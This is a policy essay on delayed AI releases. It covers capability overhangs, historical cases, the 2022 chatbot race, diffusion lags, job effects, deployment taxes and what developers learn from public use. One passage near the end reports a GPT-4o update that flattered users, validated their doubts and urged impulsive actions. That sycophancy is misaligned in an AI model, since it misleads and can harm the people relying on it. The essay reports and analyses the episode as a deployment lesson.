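If a company keeps developing AI while it delays a release, the public may get many months of progress in a single day once the delay ends. People who worry about this call the built-up progress an overhang.

The term "overhang" comes from arguments about pausing AI training, where it means something a little different. In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman uses it to mean how much more capable leading companies could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and no rule stopped them. Only some of the arguments about training pauses also apply to delayed releases.

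### What can build up during a delay

People use "overhang" for at least five things, and a selective slowdown creates only some of them.

One source of overhang is spare hardware. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. So when a new model appears, the world already has enough chips to run a very large number of copies, and anyone who gets both the model and the chips can do so. A selective slowdown adds little to this overhang. Factories keep making chips during the delay, but companies can move many of them to research.

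Spare training compute is the difference between the largest training run a company could do and the largest it has done. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, separates a "ramp-up" phase, in which developers spend more on each new run, from a "ramped up" phase, in which the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to. During the ramp-up, a company that pauses can later leap ahead by spending much more. In the ramped up phase, training runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper. A cap on training lets spare compute build up, which companies can then use when the cap is lifted. This buildup doesn't happen under a selective slowdown, because companies keep training the largest models they can afford.

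Better algorithms can also go unused. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. If researchers kept finding better methods at that rate during a two-year cap on training, the first run after the cap would achieve what would have taken eight times as much compute before it. Under a selective slowdown, a company can build each improvement into its next internal model, so unused methods don't pile up in the same way.

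Existing models also have abilities that nobody has discovered yet. Users often find that a model can do more than they thought once they give it better instructions, more computing time or software that lets it use tools. Only the company's employees can do this with an unreleased model, and they won't try everything that millions of customers would, so a selective slowdown leaves some abilities undiscovered until release.

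Finally, a company may have a finished model that it hasn't released. A selective slowdown creates this kind of overhang by definition, and the company can release the model with a single decision.

### Why nothing has to catch up

Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute would lead to fast progress later if and only if the limit ends suddenly (or companies evade it) and progress can get most of the way back to where it would have been without it.

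Progress may not return to its old trend after a pause. In one simple model, chips and ideas keep improving in the background, and a company returns to the trend as soon as the limit ends. In another, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause leaves everything a year late permanently. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. Companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done a run of 10^27 a year earlier. A company that stopped training would also miss the revenue, investment and talented staff that capable models bring in, and the direct help they give to research.

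A company that only delays a release misses much less, because it has already trained the stronger model and learned from doing so. The public moves from the old level of capability to the new one on the day the model goes on sale, with no further research needed. The only condition still in doubt is whether the delay ends suddenly.

The two kinds of delay also end by surprising different people. After a cap on training ended, the developers themselves would be working with models unlike any they had seen, whereas after a release delay, the company's staff have used the model for months and only outsiders are new to it. Most firms will take a long time to make use of it, but a programmer or hacker whose software already runs on an older model can switch within a day.

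### How large the step would be

At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, developers who release a better model every two months add about 2.3 points each time. If they keep developing at that pace but release nothing for a year, the next release adds about 14 points, nearly three times the margin by which Fable 5.2 set its record in November.

A constant delay doesn't have this effect, because the danger comes from a gap that grows large and then closes all at once. If every model comes out three months late, customers have one longer wait at the start and then still get 2.3 points every two months. If someone then abolished the delay, the capability available to the public would jump by the 3.5 points that had built up.

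A company can make the step smaller by gradually releasing some of the intermediate models it had kept back, or weaker versions of its best one, until the public has caught up. Development would continue in the meantime, so these releases would have to cover both the 14-point backlog and the new progress. The table assumes a release every two months after a year's halt.

| How the halt ends | Points per release | Public progress while catching up |
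|---|---|---|
| One release | 14 | All at once |
| Catching up over 6 months | 7.0 | 42 points a year |
| Catching up over 1 year | 4.7 | 28 points a year |
| Catching up over 2 years | 3.5 | 21 points a year |

Even if catching up took two years, public models would improve 50% faster than usual, and the public would still be behind throughout. The company would also have to test and protect a series of outdated models, which it has little commercial reason to do.

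Anthropic staged the release of its Mythos-class models by user and by subject. Partners got access first, and the public version blocked most hacking and biology requests. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. Outsiders could read about the model's capabilities before they could use anything like it, which made Fable 5 less of a surprise.

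Staging by subject limits how much the public's abilities increase at once in the subjects where a sudden jump would do the most harm, but the withheld ability can still arrive all at once later. The public's hacking tools barely improved when Fable 5 came out with safeguards, but they will improve suddenly if another developer sells an equally strong model without them.

### Whether limits end suddenly

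For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched the history of other technologies for jumps of this kind. He used a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier project on sudden progress. In several hundred graphs, he looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

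Heninger found no good example of an overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the war. Engines kept improving, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Optical cables fit the pattern better, but their pause had a technical cause, since one new generation needed three design changes at once. Heninger also looked at Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He couldn't find production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

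Heninger offers some tentative explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. The next year, a conference at Asilomar replaced it with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and students, who can't be sure it will end. And if AI companies stopped buying so many chips, chips would improve more slowly, leaving less to catch up with. People expect little overhang in other fields, such as nuclear power. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper to build, while extending the trend of the 1960s to today would make them about a million times cheaper.

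This is fairly good evidence against assuming that a jump would follow a ban on training. It is much weaker evidence about release, because Heninger looked for pauses in progress, and progress continues under a selective slowdown. His closest case even looks a bit like a delayed release. The armed forces had jet engines in the 1940s, but private buyers mostly couldn't get them until after 1958. Even then, it took five more years for one to break the record. Heninger suggests someone might have done it sooner if the record had mattered more.

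Heninger's explanations also fit delayed releases badly. A company that delays a model by choice can quickly change its mind, and investors have little reason to leave while its technology is improving. Government restrictions can be short too. The US order that took Fable 5 off the market in 2026 lasted a few weeks. A law that requires tests before every release is more like the lasting regulation he describes, but if the tests take about the same time for each model, the delay is constant and doesn't produce a jump. A delay is most likely to end suddenly when a company has voluntarily held back a model and a competitor then releases one.

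### What happened in 2022

Google and Anthropic were both holding back conversational models when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

Google had waited longest. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* relays a Wall Street Journal report that two Google researchers had built a promising chatbot by about the start of 2021. Executives reportedly feared it would harm the company's reputation and its search advertising. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, an interview with the first product manager of Google's LaMDA chatbot, describes LaMDA as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Google's leaders were still telling staff two weeks after ChatGPT appeared that the company had to move "conservatively" because of "reputational risk".

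Anthropic, then a company of roughly 50 people, finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022. Amodei told Perrigo (*Inside Anthropic*, 2024) that he held it back for more safety testing because he feared that releasing it would start a race.

Google and Anthropic both released chatbots soon after ChatGPT succeeded. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* explained at the time that Google had less reason to wait, because it could now lose the market and the criticism it had feared would fall on ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red", as The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) recounts, and hurried out Bard. Bard's first demonstration, in February 2023, went badly, and Mollman (2023) reported on a staff meeting where employees questioned their chief executive about the company's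 plans. Anthropic released Claude in March. On a podcast quoted by NDTV, Amodei later summed up the reasoning as "Okay, the arms race has kicked off", so Anthropic could release its model too.

Anthropic held back while other companies did and released only after OpenAI had. Amodei compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but it is closer to what Carlsmith calls a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. Carlsmith is writing about countries racing to build superintelligence, but the same structure would make voluntary release delays fragile. They can last for years and then all end within a few months, once one company releases.

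The case is good evidence that a delay can end suddenly, and that it may end because of a competitor rather than because the company has finished its safety work. It is weaker evidence that the delays caused the shock. OpenAI had been selling programmers access to similar models for months, so much of the surprise probably came from offering one through a free, simple chat window. The investment boom might also have followed whichever chatbot came first. If Google had released one in 2021, the public might have seen weaker versions and had more time to get used to them, but the race might also have started sooner.

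Amodei thinks that the world "gained a few months" from Anthropic's restraint and that Anthropic probably lost its chance to lead the consumer market. He has an obvious interest in making the first claim, though he also told Perrigo that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". He welcomed at least one effect of ChatGPT: regulators began paying attention to the risks he had been warning about, and in July 2023 he testified about them to the US Senate.

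A surprise release in 2026 would probably set off a smaller boom, because developers are much further along the ramp-up that Gloor describes and can't multiply their spending as they could in 2022.

### Whether a later jump is worse than steady progress

A delay might be worthwhile even if it ends in a jump. That depends largely on whether time is more valuable now or later.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped set up the group that became METR, considered this in 2023 in an argument for publishing more about what language models can do. One of his examples was agents, software that lets a model work towards a goal in many small steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, a small extra investment could bring a large improvement at any time. Working on agents early would use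 up the easy gains while the models were still weak. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day this way would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

Christiano guessed that giving up a day now would bring back half a day later, and that later time would be worth about twice as much for technical safety work because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones. On those guesses, the trade roughly breaks even. If only a fifth of a day came back, later time would have to be worth more than five times as much for the trade to be worthwhile. He expected the value of time for policy work to keep doubling, which would favour early progress, but he was still hesitant about speeding up agents on purpose.

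Releasing a model lets many more people build agents with it, so they find the easy improvements sooner. This is only a limited reason to release early, because employees will already have found some of those improvements during internal use.

Overhang can count against some kinds of restraint, but not against all of them at once. Christiano reasons that speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, so the average amount of time given back across all kinds of progress is zero. Stein-Perlman also calls the general overhang claim "far too strong", because it clearly doesn't apply to measures such as making compute more expensive. Critics of AI regulation can use overhang against almost any restraint, since every delay seems to store up something. Anyone who objects to a delay on these grounds ought to say what it stores up and why that would come out suddenly.

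felipecalerof's 2026 argument in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also rests on the idea that later time is worth more. felipecalerof defines a critical window as a range of capability just short of serious danger, where preparation does the most good. Researchers can then experiment on models that resemble the dangerous ones and use those models to help with the work. A six-month pause well before the window only delays it. If progress is still catching up after the pause when it reaches the window, the pause shortens the time spent inside it.

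Suppose the window is seven index points wide. AI passes through it in six months at the usual rate of 14 points a year, in three months if progress runs at twice that rate after a pause, and in a year if a slowdown halves the rate throughout the window. felipecalerof therefore prefers limits that loosen gradually and last until AI is through the window. A large overhang makes such limits harder to enforce, because more developers can break them and each has more to gain. A complete pause might still be right if danger could arrive without warning, or if preparation needed more time than a slowdown could provide. The overhang might also grow more slowly during a long slowdown, since chip makers would have fewer customers and less practice.

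AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a gradual option of this kind, a limit on the capability of models used to automate AI research. The limit could rise over time.

A selective slowdown cuts the time that outsiders have in the window. It doesn't lengthen the window itself, because the company keeps developing at full speed. With a release delay of 105 days, the public would first get a model from a six-month window about three and a half months after the company did, leaving about two and a half months before the company moves on to something more dangerous. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the company would be through the window in about 96 days, more than a week before the public got its first model from it.

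Delay has a different effect on harms that begin with public access, such as criminals using a model to break into computers. It gives defenders more time to prepare between the first internal use and wide availability. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers an extreme version, in which companies never advance the public frontier and keep the gap wide to give defenders as large an advantage as possible. That would cost a lot of money and require considerable discipline. If it broke down, the public would face a sudden jump in capability with less preparation than gradual releases would have given it.

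Carlsmith supports restraint, though he lists overhangs among its dangers. He estimates that an individual's background risk of death is about 0.75% a year, and that civilisation's risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay is worth it on his figures if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks achieving that reduction would be quite easy for at least the first few years.

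Those figures can't justify a selective slowdown, however. Carlsmith is discussing slower development, which gives researchers more time before stronger models exist. Delaying a release doesn't give them that time, so its benefit has to come from what people do while they wait. Stein-Perlman thinks that companies could get most of the benefit to safety research by sharing unreleased models with safety researchers, whereas preparing society seems to need widespread deployment, although alarming demonstrations could help. A jump of three or four points after a few months of repairing software may well be better than releasing the model at once. A year's halt and a 14-point jump are much harder to defend if most of the people who need to prepare can't start until they have the model.

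## Diffusion lags: the years between release and widespread use

Most workplaces respond to a jump in capability far more slowly than programmers or hackers do. A company can put a model on sale in a day, but a firm that buys it still has to connect it to company records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The diffusion lag, the time between a technology's availability and its widespread effective use, lasted decades for some of the most important past technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, delaying a release by a few months might hardly matter to most people.

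### Why factories were slow to benefit from electricity

New York and London had power stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. The economic historian Paul David, who made this delay famous, used it in *Computer And Dynamo* to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s.

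In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors often just attached them to the old shafts, so each motor drove a group of machines. The bigger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order the work required, and a change in one department no longer stopped all the others. These changes let factories produce more with the same labour and capital, and Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers this more important than the energy saved.

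Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that replacing a working steam-powered plant was usually unprofitable. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until large regional power stations lowered its price during the First World War. For about three decades, US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, but from 1919 to 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year.

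Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, so widespread adoption came before most of the benefit. Electricity does not explain all of the productivity surge that followed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work at about the time electricity made it easier.

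### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to pay for new processes, training and reorganisation. It records this spending as a cost of the current year, although the spending builds something the firm will use for years. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises.

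Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the redesign is worth as much as the missing units. The next year, the ten return to their old jobs and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the firm is only 15% more productive than it was before the redesign.

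According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), the three economists found that productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed once they counted such hidden investments. The index also says the lag can last 20 to 30 years for major technologies. For a single firm adopting AI, it assumes that the costs fall mainly in the first 12 to 18 months and that the benefits arrive over 24 to 42 months. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data that show the same pattern in early industrial uses of AI, with disruption at first and later improvement at most firms. A government that judged a newly released model by its first year of productivity figures would probably undervalue it.

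### How quickly AI is spreading

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. In the United States, 46% of workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% at the end of 2024.

AI use varies widely around these averages. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore used AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. Within the United States, reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Most software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration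 into clinics and training. These two periods aren't quite comparable, because the medical one starts from a research result and includes time before clinics can buy the system.

Adoption has continued since then. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that adoption of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had reached 22 to 29% by February 21, 2026. Anthropic's fast revenue growth in 2026 also suggests wider use, though the company may have taken some of that revenue from rivals. In *Load-Bearing* (December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned that AI was rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

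None of these figures measures how much work has changed. A survey of users counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who hands most of a job to an agent. Similarly, a factory with one electric motor driving its old shafts would have counted as electrified.

### What has happened to jobs

Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that since late 2022, employment has fallen among young people in the US occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown. In the United Kingdom, firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

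Some freelancers felt the effects almost immediately. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one online platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Clients who hire writers by the job can stop hiring them without reorganising anything, so the diffusion lag gave these writers very little protection.

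Most of this research measures how exposed an occupation is to AI, because data on actual use are scarce. Most of it also covers models much weaker than those of late 2026. It is decent evidence that the early effects were concentrated in a few groups, but it doesn't show that the effects of current models will stay small.

Electrification had mixed effects on workers as well. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron compared individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified became more productive than those that didn't. Average wages rose, but skilled workers gained more than others and labour's share of income fell.

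### What a one-year delay adds

Suppose a company finishes a model today, and firms need four years of preparation to use it widely. The company delays release for a year but keeps developing, then releases its best model.

If firms can't start preparing until release, a one-year delay means widespread use arrives after five years instead of four, and the public loses a year of benefits. The long lag makes the delay look small by comparison but doesn't reduce this loss. Firms also start with a more capable model. At recent rates, a year of progress means about 14 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or tasks about ten times as long on METR's measure.

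Firms may instead be able to prepare with older models, by putting their records in order and teaching staff to check a model's work. Let q be the useful preparation they do during a year of delay, as a fraction of what they would have done with the new model. Widespread use then comes 1 − q years later than it would have without the delay, and 4 − q years after release.

Suppose the model would eliminate 8% of the jobs in an occupation, with the losses spread evenly from release to widespread use. The last column assumes that an extra year of capability development raises the total to 10%. Both percentages are illustrative.

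| | Widespread use | Time from release | Jobs lost per year (8% in total) | Jobs lost per year (10% in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Year 4 | 4 years | 2.0% | – |
| One-year delay, no preparation (q = 0) | Year 5 | 4 years | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| One-year delay, half the usual preparation (q = 0.5) | Year 4.5 | 3.5 years | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| One-year delay, full preparation (q = 1) | Year 4 | 3 years | 2.7% | 3.3% |

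With full preparation, the delay makes the public wait hardly any longer, but workers go through the change in three years instead of four. The yearly rate of job cuts matters because some people leave an occupation anyway. If 2.5% retire or move on each year, employers can cut 2% of jobs a year by not replacing them all. To cut 3.3% a year, they have to dismiss people. Young people looking for a first job would have trouble in both cases.

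Real firms are probably somewhere in between. A clinic that needs approval for a particular product can do little before it exists, whereas a software company can build most of its testing and review around an older model. Preparation can also go to waste. Factory owners who fitted electric motors to their old shafts had to rebuild later to get the full benefit. Similarly, a firm that designs its work around a weak model that needs constant checking may have to redesign it for a stronger one.

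Short delays matter most where adoption is fast. The 105-day wait for Fable 5 would add 29% to a one-year lag, but only about 6% to a five-year one. So a rule that delays every release by a few months would mainly affect programmers and others who adopt quickly. It would do little to protect or harm workers in slower industries.

### Whether slow diffusion is protection enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think diffusion already limits how fast AI can change society. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they separate the invention of AI methods, the making of products, and adoption, each with its own speed limit. They expect transformative effects to take decades. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover, over drastic restrictions, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns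 out to resemble earlier technologies. In slides of the same title, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion."

Their more recent essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), gives more weight to fast progress in AI itself. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they want to know how to make trials faster. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

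The evidence from electricity and medicine supports the claim that diffusion takes decades on average, but it supports that claim less well for the people affected first, such as the freelance writers. Even if diffusion takes decades across the whole economy, that doesn't help someone whose occupation shrinks in two years.

A selective slowdown also leaves hospitals and banks further behind AI companies, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't remove. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that in their account, progress comes from feedback between research and real-world use, while in the rival scenario AI 2027, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. An AI company has an unusually short diffusion lag for its own models because its staff are experts and need no one else's approval. Anthropic's staff, for example, started using Mythos Preview after a 24-hour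 review. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't limit what such a company can do internally.

### Whether agents will shorten the lag

An agent can use software made for people, so a firm may not need to rebuild its systems before using one. The agent can also do some of the rebuilding, as Fable 5 did with Stripe's code. *Agentic Much?* says that stronger models contributed to the adoption of coding agents in 2025 and could do so again. If so, withholding a stronger model might also make hesitant firms take longer to decide that AI is worth adopting.

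The GitHub figures support this view for programming. Programmers can test an agent's work quickly and undo its mistakes, which is much harder in a hospital. More capable agents may make some firms more cautious. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* presents a mathematical model in which a firm chooses how much AI to use and how much to spend on security. If a security breach would be very costly and the firm's controls are weak, better AI can lead the firm to use less of it, because a more capable system comes with authority over more of the business. Better controls make this result less likely.

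*When Task Structure Is Ignored* simulates firms that, under pressure to show results, hand work to agents before they understand the tasks or redesign the process around them. Risks build up, managers tighten control, and the results disappoint. Both papers describe models rather than measurements, but they fit the history of electricity well, since factory owners could buy a motor long before they knew how to rebuild a factory around it. Agents will probably shorten the lag a lot in software and office work that is easy to check, but approval, liability and trust will take longer to change.

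### Slowing job losses on purpose

If adoption speeds up, governments may want to slow it. Bengio and colleagues list pacing AI deployment among the proposed ways to give workers time to adapt. Retraining is another common proposal, but they say the evidence that it works is mixed. They also warn that it is hard to predict whether a given system will replace workers, help them or create new jobs.

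felipecalerof proposes a tax on deployment that rises with the capability of the model. The idea is that weaker models mostly help workers, while stronger ones replace them. A flat tax would burden both, whereas a rising one would slow only the second. felipecalerof isn't sure that replacement really tracks capability, and would introduce the tax only if economic data showed that it did. If job losses tracked the amount of AI use instead, a flat tax would be better, and if AI replaced few workers, there would be no need for either.

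A release delay is a crude version of this tax, with a prohibitive rate on the newest model that falls to zero on the day of release. An actual tax could come down gradually, and it would let the most valuable uses go ahead in the meantime. It would also raise money when revenue from taxes on wages might be falling.

felipecalerof admits that capability is hard to measure for tax purposes, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how high the tax can go. Suppose an employee costs $50,000 a year, the best commercial model can do the same job for $20,000, and an open-weight model can do it for $25,000. The tax would have to exceed 150% before the employee became cheaper than the commercial model. But at any rate above 25%, the employer would switch to the open-weight model, and the employee would lose the job anyway. The tax can protect only those jobs that untaxed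 models can't do.

The early evidence on jobs doesn't support a tax on the most capable models either. The version of ChatGPT that reduced freelance writers' work within four months of its release was far weaker than today's leading models, so a tax that started near the current frontier would miss the kind of job loss for which the evidence is clearest. The case for the tax depends on future models replacing people in work that weaker ones can't do. That is plausible, and a good reason to collect better data now.

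The tax would be a selective slowdown if a government adopted it without other measures, because AI companies could keep developing stronger models and, unless the tax covered internal use, use them untaxed. felipecalerof would pair it with limits on the computing power companies use for research. felipecalerof also expects political support for measures such as unemployment compensation to be strongest just as job losses begin, and thinks people would prepare better if they could see the capabilities causing those losses. A long release delay would hide those capabilities until they could replace workers.

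### Whether organisations can afford to wait

The University of Maryland essay *The Deferral Trap* examines the same lag from the perspective of adopting organisations. Many institutions consider it responsible to move slowly, study the risks and wait for rules to mature. The essay accepts that AI systems can be opaque, hard to govern and dangerous in high-stakes settings, but disputes that waiting is safe. David Mussington, a professor at the university's School of Public Policy, applies this point to security and asks whether organisations can keep deferring "governed adoption" while their adversaries do not.

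This criticism is fair when an organisation does nothing while it waits. A hospital that waits learns little about supervising AI, while the models it will eventually have to manage get stronger. After two years at the recent pace, it would start with models about 28 index points more capable. But waiting does much less harm if the organisation spends the time training staff and setting rules, and it may do none if the early product turns out to be bad. *Load-Bearing* describes the opposite failure, in which operators of critical infrastructure adopt AI faster than they can protect themselves. A general call to hurry would make that problem worse.

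*The Deferral Trap* is also mainly about organisations that choose to wait, whereas under a selective slowdown a hospital can't buy the newest model however well it has prepared. It can still adopt older models under proper controls, which would move it from the second row of the table towards the last. The hospital would lose less time to the delay, but its staff would then have less time to adjust once the stronger model arrived.

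## Learning about harms from use: the economic case for and against early release

A hospital that starts using a new model will find faults that its developer missed. Some harms are too rare to turn up in testing, and others depend on what customers do with the product. If a problem occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 10,000 conversations. A million customers who each have one conversation will see it about ten times in total. Many people conclude that companies should release AI early and in small steps, while mistakes still do little harm. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, and a long release delay interrupts it.

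The strength of the case for early release depends on how much people can learn about harms only from public use. Two economic studies give nearly opposite advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about this. OpenAI's releases since 2019 provide some evidence.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes paragraphs of text, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it at first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It released the 355 million parameter version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the nine months gave researchers time to study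 each size and the public time to adapt. OpenAI seems to have adopted this plan after the February announcement. MIT Technology Review reported that the company at first withheld the full model and moved to a "staged release" in May.

After the first releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched online forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing the model, but OpenAI found no sign that they had done so, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Programmers used the smaller versions to build writing aids and code-completion tools.

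By August, OpenAI also had early results from research partners, who could study the full model before its release. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. This made OpenAI more cautious. In November, readers gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the August one, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Another partner had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

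Most of these findings came from researchers testing the models. Cornell could have run its surveys even if OpenAI had released nothing. Public use mainly showed that amateurs did little harm with a fairly weak text generator, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. GPT-2 is therefore only modest evidence that developers can learn things from release that they can't learn from testing.

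A staged release also works only while the later stages stay secret. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019, and other developers had released larger models by November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

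### What testing missed in later models

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to programmers in June 2020, beginning with a small private trial. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited how much text customers could generate at once, because earlier disinformation campaigns had used long articles. In a pilot with a few customers, the limit made little difference to violations.

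Testers could have found that GPT-3 was able to write medical spam, but they could hardly have known how many people would want to use it for that. This is better evidence than anything in the GPT-2 release that developers learn about harms from use, although a small pilot would have been enough to learn some of the lessons.

OpenAI later set out this reasoning as a general doctrine in *How we think about safety and alignment*, arguing that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that a world-changing system would appear suddenly. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, disputed this history. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one.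 Brundage's account is more convincing, because OpenAI's version treats caution and learning from use as alternatives, although the company did both in 2019.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it so eager to please that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automated tests and that the small group of customers who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company saw the problem two days after completing the release and began restoring the old version the next day.

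OpenAI staff had discussed flattery as a risk for some time without adding a test for it to the release process. Such a test would probably have caught the fault, so this isn't a clear case of a harm that only wide use could reveal. The customer trial missed it because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. But OpenAI also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier, and it could not have learned this without a public product.

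### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call that outcome a disaster. Each sector of the economy uses either an old, safe technology of quality Q_O or a new one of quality Q_N, which improves faster. The other variables are:

- μ, the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen
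- λ, the yearly rate at which it would arrive
- η, the probability that a sector using the new technology can't switch back afterwards
- α, how well the new technology suits the sector
- D, the yearly damage in the sector for each unit of Q_N
- ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N, the growth rates of the two technologies

A sector should switch to the new technology when

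αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology. It equals the chance of a disaster after which the sector can't switch back, multiplied by the sum of the old technology's output and the net damage from the new one.

The key assumption is that μ, the perceived probability of a disaster, falls with each year that passes without one, and at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Waiting then provides information and keeps sectors from getting locked into the technology. The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first, and adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later.

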